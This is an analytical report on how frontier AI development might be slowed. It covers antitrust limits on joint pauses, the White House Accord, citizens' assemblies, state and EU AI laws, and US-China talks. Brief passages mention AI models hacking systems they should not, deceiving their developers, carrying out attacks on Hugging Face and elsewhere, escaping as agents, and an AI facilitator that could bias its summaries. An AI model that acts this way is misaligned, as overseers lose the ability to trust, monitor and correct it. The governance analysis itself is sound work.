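Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission for its November delay. Nor does it normally stop companies from jointly asking Congress for a law. If Congress then ordered all of them to wait 60 days, complying would not be collusion. This is a practical reason to seek legislation, besides the doubts about voluntary promises.

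Companies that want to agree to slow down can reduce their antitrust risk in a few ways. Congress can pass an exemption. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets companies make certain agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

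Amodei's September essay asks for a waiver, according to The New Indian Express. Congress hadn't passed one by early December, and no agency seems to have announced any other clearance. Even so, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and others, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Discussing a pause isn't the same as agreeing to one, but if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later paused in the same week, a lawyer for an unhappy customer would probably cite those discussions as evidence of an agreement.

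An antitrust exemption would be risky because it would suspend one of the main legal checks on the few companies whose power is already a concern, and it would give their executives a reason to meet regularly. A narrow exemption would reduce this risk. It might cover only dangerous research, expire after a year unless Congress renewed it, require a government official at every meeting, and ban any discussion of prices or customers.

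### The White House Accord and the October plan

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they hack systems they shouldn't;
- a team that checks whether the monitoring works;
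- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, though the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

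The accord contains no limit on speed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its starting principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. That is almost exactly Zuckerberg's position, and he called the accord "a significant positive step". Amodei could sign too, because the accord endorses outside evaluators. They agreed on the parts of Amodei's plan that don't require any company to wait for another.

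Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading companies were creating "a national self-governing structure". The column describes companies working on "different versions" of voluntary self-regulation, rather than the new institution with members and a rulebook that the phrase suggests. Much of the column is about money. Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a fund for public benefit, Musk had promised a SpaceX share to every American child, and Altman had floated giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI.

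None of those gifts would slow AI down. They may make a slowdown harder, because a government or a charity that owns shares in a developer loses money when the developer does. VandeHei and Allen also saw a limit to companies' ability to govern themselves, since the White House had just told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

The voluntary structure was still incomplete in early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from 2 December, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. By then Amodei was asking Congress to act and wrote that the only way to get every company to comply is "to mandate it in law".

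### Self-policing and the charge of a cartel

Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In a newsletter about the article, he writes that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the listing. He also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that they have an effect only because the government can punish the bank.

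Amodei replies in his November essay that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He and Karpf therefore disagree less than the title of Karpf's article suggests. They mainly differ over whether voluntary steps are worth much before a law exists. METR can't fine Anthropic, but it can publish a report that Anthropic would rather keep private, and investors may sue a listed company whose public statements turn out to be false. These are real penalties, though much weaker than losing a banking licence.

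The charge that Amodei wants a cartel comes mainly from the right. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would stifle new companies with burdens that only rich, established ones can bear. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, made a similar complaint about the November essay, calling audits and evaluators "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If they cost $20 million a year, for example, they would equal 0.04 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026, but a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget.

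A joint slowdown could also be profitable. Developers spend heavily on research largely because their rivals do, so if they all cut back together, none would lose customers to the others. OpenAI spent very roughly $8 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025, so cutting that by a quarter would save it about $2 billion a year. An agreement that saves each member that much deserves suspicion whatever its stated purpose. Fist and colleagues suggest giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. This version may be harder to abuse, because a company that responded to the incentives would spend the money elsewhere instead of keeping it.

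The cartel charge is weaker against a voluntary slowdown by the leaders alone, because their competitors could catch up. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so the leaders would lose their advantage if they alone stopped for four months. The charge is stronger against rules that bind everyone, the kind Amodei prefers, because those would also hold back the companies that might otherwise catch up.

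The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to companies whose models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It would identify these companies at first by how much computing power they use, and later by what their models can do. That would exempt most start-ups and the small custom models that Sacks worries about. But some of the models that most concern safety researchers are small ones that anyone can download and alter, and a law that exempted more of these to protect competition would reduce what its slowdown covers.

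## Giving the public a say

The plans for pacing AI described so far came from executives, employees, officials and researchers. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that such people settle high-stakes questions in private meetings, and that the standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be no more democratic. Elections give Americans some say, but nobody outside the United States can vote for the officials best placed to regulate most of these companies. Some political scientists want to give the wider public a say through citizens' assemblies, and several developers have tried smaller experiments.

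### What polls can show

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more caution. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

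The pause in the Journal's poll covered more than data centres, so someone who only wanted to stop one near their home might have supported it. Quinnipiac's question mentions a downside, which usually makes answers more informative, but the downside is slower AI development, and many Americans already think AI is developing too fast. A question about accepting a two-year delay in new medicines would be harder to answer.

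Polls are less clear about who should decide. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, but that one survey found they trust independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. Democrats and independents trusted the government least, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If he is right, some of those answers would change after an election.

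A poll records what people think before they have looked into a question or heard anyone disagree. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the "deliberative poll" to deal with this. Pollsters question a random sample, give the same people balanced information and time to discuss it, and then question them again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time. The rest of the public hasn't been through this process and may think differently, so a government that acted on those answers could still face angry voters.

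### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly goes further than a deliberative poll, because its members write recommendations. Organisers usually invite many people at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the members match the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* calls the result a microcosm of the population. Members hear evidence from experts and advocates on different sides and question them. They then discuss the evidence in small groups, where facilitators stop anyone from dominating, and vote. DemNext, which promotes assemblies, says in *AI Governance* that the aim is common ground among a supermajority, well over half of the members.

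In *Citizens' Assemblies*, Stefanotti compares choosing assembly members by lottery to jury duty. Her guest Claudia Chwalisz, DemNext's founder, argues that lotteries remove electoral incentives, since members can't seek re-election and have no campaigns to pay for. The two AI super PAC networks spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections, but such spending couldn't affect who a lottery selects. Companies could still lobby members once their names were known, so organisers may need to keep the names private.

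Taiwan used an assembly in 2024 to deal with online advertisements in which scammers impersonated people using AI. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do. It chose 447 people who together resembled the population and put them in online groups of ten. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised the discussion and prompted quiet people to speak. A group could put forward a proposal only if all ten members could live with it. In the final vote, 85 percent agreed with the combined package, and the other 15 percent said they could accept it. Legislators from several parties then supported it, and Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year.

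That is the organiser's own account. The government already wanted to stop the scams, and some of the fall may have come from steps it would have taken anyway. The decision rule also limits what such an assembly can recommend. If 85 percent of people would accept a proposal, the chance that nobody in a random group of ten objects is about 20 percent (0.85¹⁰). In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI. If the same share would accept a ban, the chance is about 1 percent. Discussion can win people over, but the rule favours moderate proposals, and an assembly on AI that used it would probably not recommend a ban.

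### What happened to assemblies' advice

Ireland is the usual example of success. Between 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. A large majority wanted to change the ban, and 64 percent of those voting wanted abortion to be available for any reason. A parliamentary committee took up the assembly's report, and in the 2018 referendum 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

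In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying how the Canadian province elected its legislature. It recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, the proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote, short of the 60 percent the government required. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39 percent. The assembly's near-unanimity didn't carry over to voters who hadn't spent most of a year studying the subject.

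The French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 is harder to classify. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that favours assemblies, says more than 60 percent of the proposals are now in policy. But President Macron, who had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", rejected a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. In 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Both judgements could be fair if the government adopted many of the easier proposals and weakened or dropped the ones that mattered most.

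Two recent American cases are unfinished. In New Hampshire, 56 residents spent three days on affordable housing in 2026 and agreed on six proposals, each with at least 70 percent support. Twelve legislators, six from each party, will decide which become bills in January 2027 (Wilkinson, *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature*). An assembly on Connecticut's property taxes announced its recommendations shortly before McEnroe and Reyes interviewed two of its members in November (*We don’t need politicians*, 2026).

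Randomly selected citizens can evidently handle difficult subjects, and they agree with each other more than politicians do. Whether their advice has any effect depends mostly on what the authorities have agreed to do with it. An assembly on AI would also face a problem that Ireland's did not, because some people could make billions by ignoring its advice.

### Landemore's proposal for a world assembly

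Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wants to do this for the whole world. She and two colleagues had already made the general case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang answered Amodei's essay on slowing down with *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). It proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

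Her argument starts with why developers don't slow down. She thinks the race is more like a "stag hunt" than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare. Similarly, a developer or a country might prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead and still race because it doesn't trust its rivals.

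The second version of the earlier two-company example, where one racing company is as dangerous as two, is a stag hunt. Company A prefers to slow down if it is sure enough that B will too, so a trustworthy report about B could change A's choice without any threat or penalty.

Landemore says such assurance requires verification and a witness every party believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the developers bring in the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so she doubts that the evaluators' reports would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that no company or state controlled might be more believable. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would probably have to set the thresholds and rely on evaluators to check that developers stay within them.

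If the assembly had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American. Members from China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, would hold about a fifth of the seats, and nearly all the rest would go to people who bear the risk without building the technology. This is fair by the standard that those at risk should take part in the decision. But organisers couldn't easily hold a lottery in China without the government's permission. The US government would distrust Chinese members whom their own government had helped choose, but the Chinese government might not accept the result if it had no part in choosing them.

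Landemore had described how a worldwide process could work a month earlier. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out three tiers, intended to produce a global constitution for AI:

- Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and AI models combine the answers into a draft within months.
- People discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
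- Countries hold assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that can ratify, change or replace the draft.

The first tier is fast because the companies already reach so many people. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. But this tier would make the process depend on the companies at the start, and Landemore wants the United Nations, an organisation of governments, to convene the final assembly. Independence from companies and governments would therefore have to come from the rules, such as those on who picks the experts and who can cut off the funding.

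She compares the force of such a constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. She also expects that countries and companies that refuse to take part will lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals for chips. But an assembly doesn't control the supply of chips, so other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties.

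The governments that matter most showed little interest in Amodei's more modest plan. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) cites reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry criticised "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's call for continued chip restrictions. Trump's reported view is a problem for the stag hunt argument as well as a political obstacle, because a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated sees less to gain from a joint slowdown and may prefer racing even if he is sure that China would keep its word.

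### What developers have tried

Developers ran several experiments in public input between 2022 and 2024, and a few since.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | How to handle bullying and harassment | Participants' opinions after online discussion |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules a chatbot should follow | A test model trained on the public's rules |
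| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | How to collect public input on AI | Prototype methods |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | What chatbots should tell users and how long to keep data, among other things | Participants' opinions after discussion |
| Anthropic's AI interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for | A record of users' answers |

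None of these exercises was binding on the company that ran it. Anthropic's 2023 experiment came closest to letting the public write something the company would use. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and location, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

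The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) found that the public's version was less biased on nine social dimensions and equally good at its tasks. This suggests that public input needn't make a model worse. But participants voted on statements without discussing them face to face, so the exercise was more like a poll than an assembly.

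Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from the public.

OpenAI's programme funded ten teams to test different methods, so it had no single question or sample. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules in response. That gave the public some influence, though OpenAI decided which changes to make.

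Meta ran its 2022 forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. It was one of the largest of the experiments, and the most deliberative, because members of the public discussed the subject in small groups online. In the 2023 forum, most participants thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers if users knew about it, a view that presumably suited Meta. Landemore calls the two AI forums "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and wants Meta to replace them with a permanent institution.

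The more recent exercises mostly study users. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews reached far more people than its 2023 experiment, but all the participants had chosen to use Claude. People who avoid AI or lost a job to it were much less likely to take part. Anthropic also asked what people wanted from AI, but not how fast companies should build it.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls Anthropic's 2023 exercise "little more than dressed up 'market research'", because the company decided whether and how to use the answers. It adds that developers ask people how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. The first criticism applies to every exercise in the table. The second applies especially to Anthropic's question, because choosing rules for a chatbot takes for granted that there will be one.

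Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that "systems of representative government" might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are slow. An assembly could avoid part of that delay. New Hampshire's took three days, and Anthropic wouldn't need a new law to promise to follow an assembly's advice on a question chosen beforehand.

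### Expertise and the agenda

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that an assembly's best task is to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it. Members wouldn't have to diagnose a technical emergency to do this, which matters because most people can't tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability is any good. An assembly could settle a question that the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open, which is how low the risk must be before anyone may build such AI. Scientists can estimate the risk, but they can't determine by experiment how much of it is acceptable. An assembly could decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If experts then put a system's risk at 1 in 100, its developer would have to make it a hundred times safer.

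Facts and values are hard to separate completely, because experts disagree widely about the risk. The members would have to decide which experts to believe, and that is a technical judgement as well as a moral one. Juries do this when expert witnesses contradict each other, and they sometimes believe the wrong one.

The pace of AI progress also keeps an assembly from approving models one by one. The French convention took about nine months. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise by more than 10 points in that time, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An assembly could instead set a rule for companies and inspectors to apply to each new model, and meet again every year or two to revise it.

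Whoever chooses the question, the witnesses and the briefing papers can influence the answer without breaking any rule. An assembly that hears only developers talking about extinction risk may never discuss jobs, and one asked how fast to build superintelligence hasn't been asked whether to build it. An AI facilitator, the same kind of model that outargued elite debaters, could also favour one side in its summaries, probably without the members noticing. Landemore acknowledges that AI models aren't neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any society on earth.

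Organisers can reduce this influence by letting opponents choose some witnesses, letting members call their own, and publishing everything the members see. Two assemblies could also consider the same question, with different organisers and AI models. If both reached similar conclusions, it would be harder to argue that an organiser had produced the result. Tang claims that assemblies of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same things. If so, two small assemblies would be a better use of money than one large one.

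### Giving the result force

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes studies of online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. According to these studies, such platforms can attract many people but give them no real influence unless an institution has committed to act. AI developers' experiments with public participation fit that pattern.

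Government contracts are one way to create a commitment. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by developers, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of them.

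This would give ordinary people more power over developers than any of the exercises so far. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure the government can apply as a customer. But experts in government and industry would write the training materials, and a government agency would screen the drafts, so the council would need some protection from both. The council would decide how models behave, but not how quickly companies make them more capable. Congress could address pace by having a council set conditions that a company must meet before training its next model.

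A world assembly has no government behind it, and critics say it has no right to decide anything. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan attack on the employees' letter of July 2026, argues that any international body for slowing AI would restrain only the United States, because nobody could check whether China complied. Verification is a real problem, but the complaint about sovereignty applies less to an assembly that can only make recommendations, since Congress could reject them.

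Supporters can reply that nobody elected the developers' chief executives either, and their decisions already affect people in every country. That is a good reason to limit the executives' power, but it doesn't justify giving that power to 1,000 strangers. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects assemblies with what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called "descriptive representation", the idea that representatives should resemble the people they represent. A farmer in Kenya may share the traits used to select me in a lottery and still vote for something I would hate, and I couldn't vote him out.

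Tang accepts that a world assembly chosen by lottery would leave out nearly everyone, and wants local meetings to supply the assembly with knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research should focus on lasting publics instead of temporary assemblies. Unions, parties and churches, for example, can keep pressing a company years after an assembly has ended.

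Some of the groundwork for a world assembly already exists. In 2021, organisers brought together 100 people from around the world online to discuss climate change before that year's UN summit. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor that would also start with climate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by several research groups, calls for citizens' deliberation to become part of the UN's talks on governing AI.

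An assembly with a place in those talks could put its recommendations to governments directly, but it would still have to persuade them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began with more official support than an assembly's recommendations would have. In 1948, 48 governments voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained, but the two main treaties based on it still didn't come into force until 1976.

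## Laws, governments and agreements between states

A citizens' assembly can recommend limits on AI, but governments have the courts and inspectors to enforce them. A developer that wants to lead a consensus should therefore support laws that restrict its own work, give governments evidence before they demand it, and accept rules made outside its home country. Most leading developers now say they favour regulation, but their actions on particular laws are better evidence of whether they do.

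### What the laws require

American states have mostly chosen transparency laws. Amodei explains the reasoning in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which tests or safeguards would matter, so a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real dangers. Making developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents would produce the evidence for better laws later. He counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from early 2026) among the transparency laws. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them.

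| Law | Main duties of the largest frontier developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, in force from January 2027) | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
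| AI Act, European Union (2024) | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with annual revenue of $30 billion, Anthropic's rate in the spring of 2026, takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. California's $1 million fine is therefore unlikely to stop a developer that stands to gain from breaking the rules, though publishing a false safety report could also get it into trouble with investors. The largest European fine for a company with that revenue would be $900 million.

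California's SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer if that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it. A developer that wanted to give governments evidence before they demanded it would report such an attack even if the law did not require it, but Google took four months to disclose the attacks its model carried out in May.

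SB 813, a California bill that stalled in 2025, would have rewarded developers instead of fining them. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who chose to get a certificate would have had some protection from lawsuits by people their models harmed. But certifiers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, and victims would have lost some of their power in court. In his June essay, Amodei also accepts private evaluators licensed by the government, but he would make the tests compulsory.

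### Which companies backed them

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let companies satisfy a state law through voluntary agreements. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September, before the legislature's final vote. Meta called it a positive step after it became law.

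New York's first version was stricter and would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, replied that he had written it to exclude them. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

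Amodei now lists the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, without mentioning Clark's criticism. OpenAI's record is more awkward because its president was a major donor to the network that spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the law. He gave his own money, not the company's, but that probably didn't reassure New York legislators much.

Developers have also become more willing to accept European rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so its refusal mostly means it has to show compliance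 another way.

A company's support for a transparency law such as SB 53 is fairly weak evidence that it will accept limits, because the leading developers already published safety frameworks and the law mainly stops them from abandoning the practice. Amodei's June proposal would require more of developers. Those with models above a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and wants safeguards against officials using the power to favour or punish particular companies.

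That last condition matters because of how the Defense Department treated Anthropic. But a safety agency that could never stop Anthropic's own models would be useless, so Amodei is asking for a power that could cost his company billions. Anthropic also promised the proposal "substantial financial backing". Spending some of that money on a stricter bill written by someone else would be stronger evidence that the company is trying to build consensus.

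### National rules in place of state rules

Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. In March 2025, it had instead suggested to the White House that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. Whether the new position would lead to stricter regulation depends on what happens to those state laws. If Congress replaced New York's law with a weaker national one, developers would have fewer duties, even though the national rule was mandatory.

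In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Anthropic opposed the ban because it offered no federal alternative, though the company prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

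Companies reasonably object to filing different reports in fifty states. Congress could standardise the forms and deadlines while letting states set higher safety requirements. A developer could accept this compromise unless it mainly wants weaker rules.

### Whether regulation protects the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. As with the cartel charge, the worry is that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with the rules.

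In a statement the following week, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is slightly narrower than he made it sound. A smaller company that trains a frontier model doesn't have to publish a safety framework, but it still has to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents.

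The charge that regulation favors large companies is weak against SB 53. Suppose that complying costs $2 million a year. That would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold and 0.007 percent for one with $30 billion in revenue. The smaller company would bear a heavier burden but could afford it, and most start-ups would pay nothing because they fall below the threshold.

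The exemption may be too generous. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a very dangerous model before it had any revenue. A threshold based on computing power would cover it, which is one reason to prefer Amodei's June proposal to a revenue test.

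Capture is a more serious worry when it affects the content of the rules. If regulators copy leading developers' existing tests into law, those developers need to change very little, while a rival with a different and perhaps safer method has to do extra work. Amodei's essay gives a good reason not to trust any company's list of tests. He says Anthropic's own policy showed that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Legislators could reduce both problems by having an independent agency revise the tests regularly, with critics and small developers involved.

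### How Washington and Beijing responded to the call to slow down

Trump still opposed a slowdown when he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by criticizing "vicious competition". The Decoder, a German technology site, had already compared his June essay to a Cold War playbook, and Beijing might understandably agree. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, and make staying outside less and less attractive. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join later. A Chinese official could fairly ask why a government should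 slow down at the request of someone who also wants to cut off its chips. Amodei answers that powerful AI would help autocracies repress their people. That is a serious reason for the chip controls, but it will not persuade the Chinese Communist Party.

Trump's position shifted after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had tightened its chip controls only days earlier.

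Trump and Xi agreed on one specific principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this meant AI shouldn't authorise major operations by itself. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to define "major" and decide whether an officer who approves a new AI-selected target every few seconds counts as involved.

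### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the teams. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

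The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and wrote "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The difference in names could matter in a written agreement, because limits on superintelligence in the usual sense would cover far fewer systems than limits on AI.

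On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the 27th as the date of the next exchange. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, still described the meeting as upcoming. It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could write such duties into its own law without waiting for a treaty.

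The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement so far. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an escaped AI agent if the developer hasn't reported it. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and hire technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

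Such a warning could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow anyone's AI development. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

### How a verified slowdown would work

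In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that the project wants a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries keep improving AI slowly while others watch.

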